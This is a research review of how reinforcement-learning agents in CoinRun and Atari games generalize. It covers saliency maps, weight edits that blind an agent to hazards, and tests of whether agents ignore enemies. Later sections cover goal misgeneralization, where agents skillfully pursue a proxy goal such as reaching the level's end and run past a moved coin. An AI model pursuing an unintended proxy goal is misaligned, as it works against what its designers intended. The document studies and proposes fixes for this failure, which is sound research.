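The saliency maps correctly indicated which model would be affected, but they could not show whether an agent would fail. In another case, a reward model trained on a simple grid game predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible, instead of when the agent reached one. Its predictions were wrong in a new version with two goals, but an agent trained on them earned almost the same return as one trained on the true reward. Similar errors in a policy may be more harmful, because many reward functions lead to the same best behavior, while an error in a policy directly affects the agent's actions.

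An agent can also depend on the background and fail on new levels for a different reason, such as having memorized the layouts.

### Odd signs and focused maps

The positive and negative values in an attribution map can also be hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues noticed that their buzzsaw feature sometimes raised the CoinRun agent's value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. Their best guess was that when cues appear together, the network can divide the credit between them in strange ways.

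Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Any pair of numbers that sums to two gives the same estimate on every ordinary level, so training only weakly determines which pair the network learns.

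In the second network, a map would give the wall a negative value, although a wall at the end of a level is as good a sign as the coin. That value would correctly describe the calculation, since removing the wall would raise the estimate by a point, but it would not show that the agent treats walls as dangerous. Similarly, a cloud that always appears with a saw could get a positive or negative value, depending on how much the network had already subtracted for the saw.

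A focused saliency map doesn't prove that a policy is good, either. Bertoin and Rachelson used Grad-CAM to compare agents trained with different versions of their swapping layer. The full version, which swaps only neighboring positions, produced maps focused on small areas, while a version that swapped positions anywhere in the image produced a map spread over much of the screen. Plain PPO agents also had focused maps, yet they did worse on new levels than agents trained with either version, including the one that produced the diffuse map.

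Bertoin and Rachelson concluded that a good decision depends on both which pixels the network focuses on and how it combines them. For example, two agents could both focus on the saw ahead, but only one might jump at the right moment.

### Choosing what to remove

Saliency maps can still reveal shortcuts. Greydanus and colleagues planted one by adding a row of "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent would choose. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints and others with random hint pixels. All of the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps were clearly different in all three games.

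They then showed videos of one agent from each group to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the agent that had not learned to use the hints was 35% without the maps and 58% with them. This was an easy case, though, because the shortcut was a small, separate patch that gave the answer directly. CoinRun's scenery is spread across the screen and mixed in with the objects that matter.

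Saliency maps are more useful when researchers treat them as a source of predictions to test. Michaud and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest which features matter, then using specially constructed inputs to find out what the network does with those features.

Beylier and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can be used to predict which changes will hurt agents playing Breakout. The maps assigned about 60% of relevance to the bricks for agents trained with DQN or a variant of it, and about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C. This suggested that changing the bricks would hurt the DQN agents more. When the researchers recolored the bricks, the DQN agents lost nearly all their reward and the actor-critic agents were almost unaffected. As a control, they recolored the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of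 pixels, and no group did noticeably worse.

The comparison between agents was more reliable than the percentages. All four saliency methods showed that the DQN agents relied more on the bricks, though the percentages differed. This is somewhat reassuring about the 2020 CoinRun study, which also compared agents, using a single method.

Removal tests can reveal dependencies that people would not expect. For example, a Pong agent can fail when experimenters hide its opponent. For CoinRun, the most direct test would keep a training level's layout and replace its scenery, as Lee and colleagues did with agents trained on one level. Other researchers could run this test on the agents that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels and published.

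## Do these agents ignore enemies?

The 100-level CoinRun agent's attribution maps highlighted the background, which might suggest that such agents ignore enemies. "Ignore enemies" could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

### Three meanings of "ignore"

The network may have no feature for enemies, so nothing it computes distinguishes a screen with an enemy from the same screen without one. It may have such a feature, but the policy may not use it. Or the policy may use the feature only on familiar levels, so the agent jumps over enemies on its training levels and runs into them on new ones.

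A researcher can check whether an agent's network represents enemies by training a simple classifier to predict from its hidden activations whether an enemy is nearby. The classifier should use the later layers, because the early ones are close to a filtered copy of the picture and contain traces of the enemy even in an untrained network. If the classifier succeeds, the network contains the information, but the policy may not act on it. Hüyük and colleagues' Pong agents, for example, encoded what they needed to play from new positions but still relied on the frame counter.

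To check whether the policy uses the feature, the researcher has to change the enemies and watch what the agent does. One useful comparison is between ordinary enemies and enemies that are invisible but still deadly:

*B* = *d*(invisible) − *d*(visible)

Here *d* is the percentage of levels the agent fails by hitting an enemy, and *B* is the benefit it gets from seeing enemies. An agent that ignores enemies hits them equally often in both versions, so its *B* is zero.

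| The agent has | Classifier finds enemies in the later layers | *B* on training levels | *B* on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature for enemies | No | Zero | Zero |
| A feature that the policy does not use | Yes | Zero | Zero |
| A feature that the policy uses only on familiar levels | Yes, at least on training levels | Above zero | Zero |
| A feature that the policy uses on all levels | Yes | Above zero | Above zero |

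An agent that fails on new levels could plausibly fit the last row, since it may be failing for other reasons, such as misjudging jumps over lava. Counting deaths alone does not distinguish the rows, because an agent can see an enemy, jump, and still die by landing on it.

If the policy responds to enemies only on familiar levels, the detector may be missing enemies in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, or it may be working while the later layers fail to respond. Running the classifier on new levels would distinguish these two cases.

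### Blinding a well-trained agent

Hilton and colleagues tested their main CoinRun agent, which was trained on unlimited levels, by editing its weights to make it blind to one kind of hazard at a time.

Each feature they had found corresponds to a direction *v*, a list of weights on the 32 channels of the third convolutional layer. Let *a* be the activations of those channels at one position on the screen. The edit removes the part of *a* that lies along *v*:

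*a*′ = *Pa*, where *P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. With two channels, for example, if *v* is (1, 0), the projection *P* turns the activations (5, 2) into (0, 2). The researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by *P* once, which has the same effect as applying *P* to the activations during play. Since most features were nearly single channels, the edit was almost the same as cutting one channel's connections to the next layer.

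They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. In a separate test, they made the buzzsaws invisible without changing the network. The table shows the percentage of levels failed from each cause.

| Test | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Agent blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
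| Agent blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Blinding the agent to left-moving enemies raised the number of levels it lost to them from 16 to 469, far too large an increase to be chance. The agent blinded to buzzsaws hit no more enemies than before, and the one blinded to left-moving enemies hit no more buzzsaws. But the latter did hit more right-moving enemies, probably because enemies turn around, and an agent that fails to notice one walking left may collide with it just after it turns.

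These results show that this agent has features for enemies and buzzsaws, and that its policy uses them on levels it has not memorized.

But the blindness was only partial. Full blindness to buzzsaws would have raised deaths from them by *B* = 32.20 − 0.37, or about 32 percentage points. The edit raised them by about 12 points, or 39% of that. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not get past about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers did not run the same test with invisible enemies, so we don't know how complete the blindness to left-moving enemies was.

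The backup detectors matter for the 100-level agent too. Hilton and colleagues extracted only a handful of features from each network, so even if none of an agent's extracted features responds to enemies, the network may still detect enemies in another way.

### How much reward depends on seeing a hazard

The agent blinded to left-moving enemies failed 6.1% of levels, counting all causes, compared with 0.7% before the edit. The original agent finished 68% of levels even when every buzzsaw was invisible. An agent can therefore miss some hazards and still finish most levels. An agent that dies loses only the coin, so the reward for noticing a particular hazard may be weak. Being blinded to left-moving enemies, for example, lost the agent about five coins per 100 levels.

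Five coins is so few that an agent trained on 100 levels might get them without learning to recognize enemies in general. It could learn where to jump on the few levels where the enemies are a problem, and training would reward that just as much.

This is a reason to suspect that agents trained on few levels might not learn to look for enemies, but it isn't proof. The blindness was only partial, so missing left-moving enemies probably hurts the agent more than was measured. The harm also depends on the rest of the policy, and this agent was very good at everything else. The main agent had the same weak incentive throughout its training and still learned to detect enemies, so a weak reward isn't enough to make an agent ignore them. There would also have to be an easier way to earn that reward, which a small training set might provide.

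The blinded agents had learned to detect enemies before the researchers removed part of that ability by hand, so their death rates do not show what an agent trained on 100 levels does when it meets an enemy.

### What is known about agents trained on few levels

No published study appears to have tested directly whether CoinRun agents trained on few levels ignore enemies, either by deleting, adding or moving enemies or by counting how many of the agents' deaths enemies cause. Pandey trained agents on ten levels but relied on maps of where the agents focused. The agents in *coinrun videos* run past a coin that has moved and visibly dodge monsters, but those clips were not a test of small training sets.

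Hilton and colleagues' two agents, each trained on 100 levels, failed only three or four of every 10,000 attempts at those levels, so they must have some way of getting past the enemies there. A buzzsaw stays in one place, so an agent that knows its position can jump over it without seeing it. A pacing enemy is harder to avoid this way, because the agent's arrival time varies and the scenery doesn't show where the enemy is.

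The agents trained on 100 levels were probably not completely blind to enemies on those levels. When the well-trained agent was partly blinded to left-moving enemies, they caused it to fail nearly 5% of levels, more than a hundred times the 100-level agents' failure rate from all causes on their training levels. A completely blind agent might still succeed by learning to jump over the whole stretch that an enemy patrols, or by moving so regularly that it always arrives at a safe moment. The scores don't show whether the agents respond to enemies on new levels.

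The closest experiment, in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), concerns lava. The researchers trained PPO agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 CoinRun levels, with five agents for each number. They removed the crates and every hazard except lava, and gave a reward of +5 for the coin and −5 for dying or running out of time. On unseen levels, they counted deaths separately from timeouts. Agents that performed perfectly on a small number of training levels still fell into lava on new ones.

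This shows that an agent can master a hazard in training and fail to avoid it elsewhere, but the agents may still have seen the lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect the difficulty was timing, because a character can't save itself in mid-air after a bad jump, so the fatal decision comes several steps before the death. The result may not carry over to moving enemies, because lava stays in one place and an agent could memorize its position in training.

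They also trained agents in a small grid world, where stepping onto a lava square ended the episode with a reward of −1. DQN agents still stepped onto lava in some unseen grids after training on 1,000 of them. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, on the experience the agent had gathered, to predict which moves would be fatal and block them. This reduced deaths on unseen grids. The training experience therefore contained enough information to recognize some of the danger that the agents failed to avoid. (The classifier may also have been too cautious, since with more than 100 training grids it left more of the new ones unsolved.)

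### Removing enemies in other games

Researchers have changed or removed enemies in several Atari games. In most of these experiments, the agent had trained on only one version of the game, which is an extreme case of a small training set.

Amidar is a maze game in which the player earns points for covering each segment of a grid while five enemies move along it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a DQN agent that seemed to dodge enemies skillfully, moving toward one and turning onto a side path at the last moment. The researchers wanted a program to generate explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy," but the agent did not respond consistently when they changed the situation. When they then ran the game with fewer enemies or none, the agent's score fell sharply.

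This result is strange because removing enemies should have made the game easier for an agent that was avoiding them and made no difference to one that was ignoring them. Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorized good choices for the situations it usually met. The enemies were apparently part of how it recognized those situations.

The way the enemies move may explain the drop in score. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a version of Amidar that imitates the original game by taking the enemies' default positions from a table indexed by time. If every game also starts the same way, the enemies' positions show how much time has passed, as the frame counter did in Pong, and an agent that has memorized a route could use them as a clock. But the agent had also never seen a maze without enemies,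 and this unfamiliar input could have disrupted its network for other reasons.

*Toybox* (2019), the paper on the rebuilt Atari games that Atrey and colleagues later used, describes how to investigate this by replacing the table with other rules for the enemies' movement, such as random turns or chasing the player on sight. It also points out that moving an enemy has no lasting effect while the table still controls it, because the enemy jumps back to its next listed position.

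Atrey and colleagues' survey of saliency claims includes a claim that a network ignored the enemies in Beam Rider because they were small, but no experiment backed it up. The survey also covers two cases that did have experiments. When experimenters inverted the formation of enemy ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept trying to shoot from the left and failed to clear them. This is closer to ignoring where the enemies are. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with limited air, researchers checked their reading of a saliency map by counting causes of death. The agent mostly suffocated rather than hitting enemies. A similar count would be easy to make for CoinRun.

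### The opponent in Pong

In Pong, agents can rely on the opponent and neglect the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which studies agents whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen and the distances between them, and a decision tree uses that list to choose the agent's action. The tree for Pong mostly compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

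This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball.

A correlation of 0.996 is high enough to play well. It leaves about 0.8% of the variation in the ball's height unexplained (1 − 0.996²), so the typical error is about 9% of the height's standard deviation. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the paddle's range of about 156 pixels, that standard deviation would be 45 pixels, and an estimate based on the opponent would typically be off by about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centered it on this estimate would usually hit the ball.

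The researchers then tested ordinary convolutional agents trained with PPO. Importance maps marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents used all three. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. They could no longer return the ball, although it was still visible. DQN agents failed in a similar way. The maps correctly marked the opponent as important, but they didn't show that the agents could not play without seeing it.

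Hiding the opponent also produces a picture that never occurs in normal play, and this alone could disrupt a network. A second test avoids this by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball, so that its height gives little information about where the ball is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which Delfosse also worked on, applied this change and many others to Atari games. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side has 21. When the opponent stood still after its returns, the PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15.

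The score of an agent trained with IMPALA, a different actor-critic algorithm, fell only from 9 to 6. This agent played the normal game less well, but it seems to have relied much less on the opponent. Two agents can therefore rely on different objects in the same game, and this difference can't be detected from their ordinary scores.

Agents could learn the game without relying on the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects given to their decision-tree agents, those agents learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

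### When removing danger lowers the score

The 2025 study also tested agents on easier versions of games. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo while avoiding monkeys. When the experimenters removed the dangers, human players' average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

This result has a simpler explanation than a complete failure to understand the game. Delfosse and colleagues had reported in 2024 that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. If this agent did the same, removing the monkeys removed its source of points. It was certainly not ignoring its enemies, but its score is weak evidence of whether it recognized them as dangerous.

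Other changes in the study include disabling the enemies in Seaquest, stopping the cars in Freeway, and recoloring the enemies in Venture. Recoloring an enemy tests whether the network can still detect it, while stopping or removing it tests how the policy uses that information.

A fall in score after an enemy disappears shows that the agent's behavior depended on that enemy, but not why. The agent could have treated the enemy as a danger, scored points from it, or used it to keep time or locate the ball. To show that the agent treats enemies as dangers, an experimenter also needs to put one in its path and see whether the agent avoids it.

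### The missing CoinRun experiment

The networks that Hilton and colleagues published include agents suitable for a direct test. An experimenter could run each agent on four versions of its training levels and of new levels: unchanged, with the enemies deleted, with the enemies invisible but deadly, and with an extra enemy on flat ground.

Deleting enemies is less disruptive in CoinRun than in Pong, because many ordinary CoinRun screens contain no enemy. The experimenter could pause the game just before an encounter, delete the enemy, and compare the policy's action probabilities with and without it. If the probability of jumping is the same, the agent is not responding to that enemy at that moment. Repeating the test with the same enemy on many frames would show whether the pattern is general. Making enemies invisible instead of deleting them would need some care, because the white trails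 they leave would still reveal where they are.

The experimenter should count deaths caused by enemies per enemy encountered, as well as per level. An agent that usually dies in lava near the start of new levels will meet few enemies, so they will rarely kill it even if it can't avoid them.

Witty and colleagues add a useful control by training separate agents on each altered version of the game. If those agents also do badly, the altered levels are simply harder. The experimenter would also need more than the two published agents per training set size, since the choice of training levels or the random seed could affect which features an agent uses.

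If *B* is zero on training levels, the classifier described earlier can show whether the network has an unused feature for enemies or none. If *B* is positive on training levels and zero on new ones, the agent responds to enemies only on levels it trained on.

The same tests should cover buzzsaws as well as enemies, because the results may differ. The Pong agents neglected the ball when another object predicted its position almost perfectly. On a small set of CoinRun levels, the scenery can likewise predict where a buzzsaw is, because buzzsaws never move, but it cannot predict the position of an enemy that paces back and forth. Agents trained on few levels are therefore more likely to ignore buzzsaws than enemies. An agent that ignores buzzsaws would avoid invisible ones on its training levels and run into visible ones on new levels.

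## Agents that avoid enemies but ignore the coin

CoinRun is also known for a failure in which agents do respond to enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released in 2021 and published in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the hazards but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is easy to confuse with reliance on backgrounds because both occur in the same game, but they have different causes, and the usual fix for one does not help with the other.

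### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version of CoinRun in hard mode and trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With that many levels, agents in the original game had almost no generalization gap. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin at a random spot the character could reach.

An agent that ignores the coin will often collect it anyway, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a scripted player that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. They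 also show a level where the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent.

Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline, because the agent's other skills stay the same. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so it may have responded to the coin slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found almost no difference. Their replication used another training algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory and about 100 million training levels, with results averaged over ten random seeds. The failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO, a lack of memory or a shortage of levels.

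The main agent of Hilton and colleagues has the same fault. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran it in the modified game, and it went past the coin to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident. The same agent collided with left-moving enemies much more often after Hilton and colleagues blinded it to them. So there is good evidence that this agent uses what it sees of enemies but ignores a coin in the wrong place.

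### Keeping the skills and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new setting, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, the agent instead stops doing anything sensible. Slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* give an example of a capability failure from CoinRun, in which the researchers changed the image contrast.

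Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skillfully followed the bot, repeatedly incurred penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. For this reason, although the CoinRun agent only misses a coin, both groups consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence.

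Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for this failure. First, the training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent may memorize sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Second, there must be a proxy, meaning another goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but differs from it in the new setting. In CoinRun, the proxy is reaching the right-hand end of the level. These conditions make the failure possible but don't guarantee it, because an agent could still learn the intended goal.

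Which goal the agent learns depends on what the network and the training procedure favor. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent guidance. Moving right plausibly has both advantages. The coin is out of view for most of a level, so even an agent trying to reach it would have to move right until it appeared. On ordinary levels, moving right also covers the last few steps to the coin, so the agent never needs to switch to a different rule.

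To distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit, the formal definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. The path comes either from an "agent" that is trying to maximize some reward or from a "device," a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and the "agent" explanation makes the path more probable on average.

The researchers checked this definition in a small grid world, using paths generated by a program. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 6.7% for a path that wandered until it hit a memorized route. They did not calculate these probabilities for CoinRun, and they note that doing so quickly becomes intractable in complex games. Calling the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization therefore depends on observing the agent's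 behavior.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers systems trained without reward. It also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further training. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of its goal.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues next compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

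This could mean that the critic valued the wall at the end. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor was heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. If its probability of walking through were below about 97%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so 114 times in a row.

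In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, yet the actor kept moving. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the end wall, even though the two shared a convolutional trunk.

The mismatch is not very surprising. A PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions, and in training the character could never pass through a wall, so no update trained the actor to stop at one. The researchers point out a practical consequence, which is that the actor could still learn a proxy even if the critic learned the true value of the coin.

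### Does the network detect the coin?

An agent might run past a coin because its network doesn't represent the coin, or because its policy doesn't use that information. The second explanation is at least partly right for Hilton and colleagues' agent, since one of its features responded to coins on ordinary levels and raised the value estimate there.

When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same attribution tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Several features now responded to coins, but only together with buzzsaws or colored ground. The two researchers considered the maps inconclusive.

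In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton explained why the maps are hard to interpret. The agent had trained on the original game, which shows velocity squares in the corner. The modified levels came from the Procgen version, which has no such squares, so the pictures were less familiar to the agent than the experimenters had intended. It is also unclear whether the attribution was lower because the coin detector responds less to a coin in an unusual place or because the later layers give its response less weight.

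Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities suggested it was unsure. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, then chose the action. This raised the number of coins collected, but asking at random moments worked better. The first agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

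Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should request help. One received the game's image as input, and the other received only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer.

| What the program sees | Asks for help when a coin is in view | Asks for help when no coin is in view |
|---|---|---|
| The game's picture | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

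The first program clearly used the coin. The second asked mainly near ledges, where coins often lay, and did very well. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. This may go too far, because ledges were a good enough guide that the program could have succeeded without using coin information even if the features contained it. Training a classifier to detect the coin from each layer would be a more direct test. Trinh and colleagues' result is compatible with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, which was in an earlier layer of a different network. Later layers may discard information about the coin because on ordinary levels it adds almost nothing to what the wall already shows.

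### How much variety is enough?

Training rewards going to the coin over going to the end of the level only if the two are sometimes apart. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and found that a share of 2% greatly reduced the failure. adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, estimated that it became about a third as common, and also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often. Nobody has explained why.

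When the coin is moved in only 2% of training levels, an agent gains very little reward by noticing it. If an agent that ignores moved coins still gets 59% of them, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it misses the other 41%, which is about 0.8% (0.02 × 0.41) of the coins in the whole training set. Hilton and colleagues' agent lost about six times as much by being partly blind to left-moving enemies.

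Shah and colleagues also varied the range of coin positions. When coins appeared in the last 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The program placed coins in steps of 10%, so these agents saw coins only 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, but about two thirds of the training levels had the coin away from the very end. In the earlier experiment, few training levels had the coin away from the end, but in those levels it could be anywhere, and this was also enough for the agent to learn to collect the coin in CoinRun.

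Other games need more variation during training. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. It goes to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner during training. The mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

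*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of informative levels may not be enough. Let *α* be the share of training levels on which the proxy and the real goal lead to different behavior, and suppose the return on each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy gets the maximum return on all the other levels, so its average return is at most *α* below the maximum. If training stops within *ε* of the maximum average return and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it may produce an agent that ignores the real goal. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often.

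In two of three grid games with ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were informative. In the third game, 1% was enough to stop this. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and no one had tried smaller shares in CoinRun itself.

### The two failures compared

| | Reliance on backgrounds | Ignoring the moved coin |
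|---|---|---|
| Cause | With few training levels, the scenery happens to predict what comes next | The coin is at the right-hand end of every level |
| Result on ordinary new levels | The agent often fails | The agent nearly always succeeds |
| Effect of more ordinary levels | The scenery becomes a worse guide, and the gap narrows | None, because the coin still never moves |
| Cure in the training levels | More levels, or more varied scenery for each layout | Some levels with the coin elsewhere |
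| Direct test | Keep the layout and replace the scenery | Keep the level and move the coin, with an invisible coin as the baseline |

In the strict terms of Geirhos and colleagues, reliance on backgrounds is overfitting, while heading for the right-hand end is a shortcut.

The first precondition for goal misgeneralization also connects the two failures. Training on more levels makes the agent rely less on backgrounds and teaches it to handle hazards wherever they appear. That skill also lets it run past a moved coin and reach the end safely. An agent trained on 100 levels may well ignore a moved coin too, but it fails so many new levels for other reasons that the fault would be hard to see.

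*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, which it attributes to "training on a limited amount of data." That explanation fits the 100-level agents better. The agents that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels or more, but those levels lacked variation in the coin's position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* more accurately notes that generated levels do not prevent this kind of failure.

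### When nobody knows the proxy in advance

A designer who knows that agents confuse the coin with the end of the level can move the coin to separate the two. Finding informative levels is harder when the designer doesn't know which proxy the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for such levels using the agent's regret, which is how far its return on a level falls short of the best possible return.

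A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that keeps picking high-regret levels for training will therefore show the mouse more and more levels with the cheese outside the corner. An agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also provably does well under any mix of the available levels.

In practice, the results depended on how well the program could find such levels and measure regret. One version stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and a stronger version also made small edits to the stored levels. When the stronger version could calculate the best possible return exactly, its agents learned the real goal even if only one training level in 100,000 was informative.

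That calculation required a solver written for each game. When the program instead estimated the best return from the agent's own play, the estimate could be wrong, as it was in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, but agents trained where keys are scarce learn to collect keys for their own sake. On levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return, so the program underestimated how much better it could have done. The stronger version then did worse than ordinary random training.

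Replaying levels cannot help if no informative level appears. CoinRun's standard generator never moves the coin, so a regret-based method would need level edits that move it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that such edits can work in one of their own games, but they did not test them on CoinRun.

Armstrong and colleagues' Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) instead uses new levels without information about which outcomes earn reward. After training on ordinary levels, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly running right, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for touching the coin.

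A person then looked at an example image for each candidate reward function and picked the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Player | Levels with the coin collected |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
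| ACE, after a person chose the candidate | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE uses no new reward information. The game provided none, but a person did by choosing the right goal. The fairest figure for learning without that choice is 65.42%. Unlike the standard agent, both versions also had access to the kind of level on which the researchers later tested them. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it arrived at these two candidates. The best version still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

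The final round of training was only 1/2,000 as long as the standard agent's training, so the skills needed to fetch a moved coin were apparently almost all learned before it began. This supports classifying the original failure as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

In CoinRun, the preference for the end of the level is stable across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues saw it with several seeds, and Shah and colleagues' average over ten seeds is consistent with this. Preferences between two visual cues are less predictable. Further experiments showed this with the maze agent that had learned to find a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line.

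Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to that agent's resolution made line objects vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may have chosen the gem partly because the gem was visible more often. Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, since the first agent they trained with redrawn, clearly visible objects also chose the gem.

They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that had learned to find the goal through the green channel would respond to a green line as well. Choosing the gem over the red line therefore need not show a preference for shape. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation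 in its choice between the gem and the red line. In another batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained PPO agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain color and shape, then retrained many of them with a different object. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and agents learned a new feature less strongly when another feature appeared in both stages.

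Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which every feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed total. In a simplified case, the total is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" are each worth 0.5. A red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.25 to each of its features. "Red" is then worth 0.75, "ring" 0.25 and "cross" still 0.5. As a result, the agent values a red cross at 1.25, more than the red ring, its latest goal, which is worth 1.

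The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. With 57 free parameters, it fitted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried, although a version that ignored the order of the two stages did nearly as well. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

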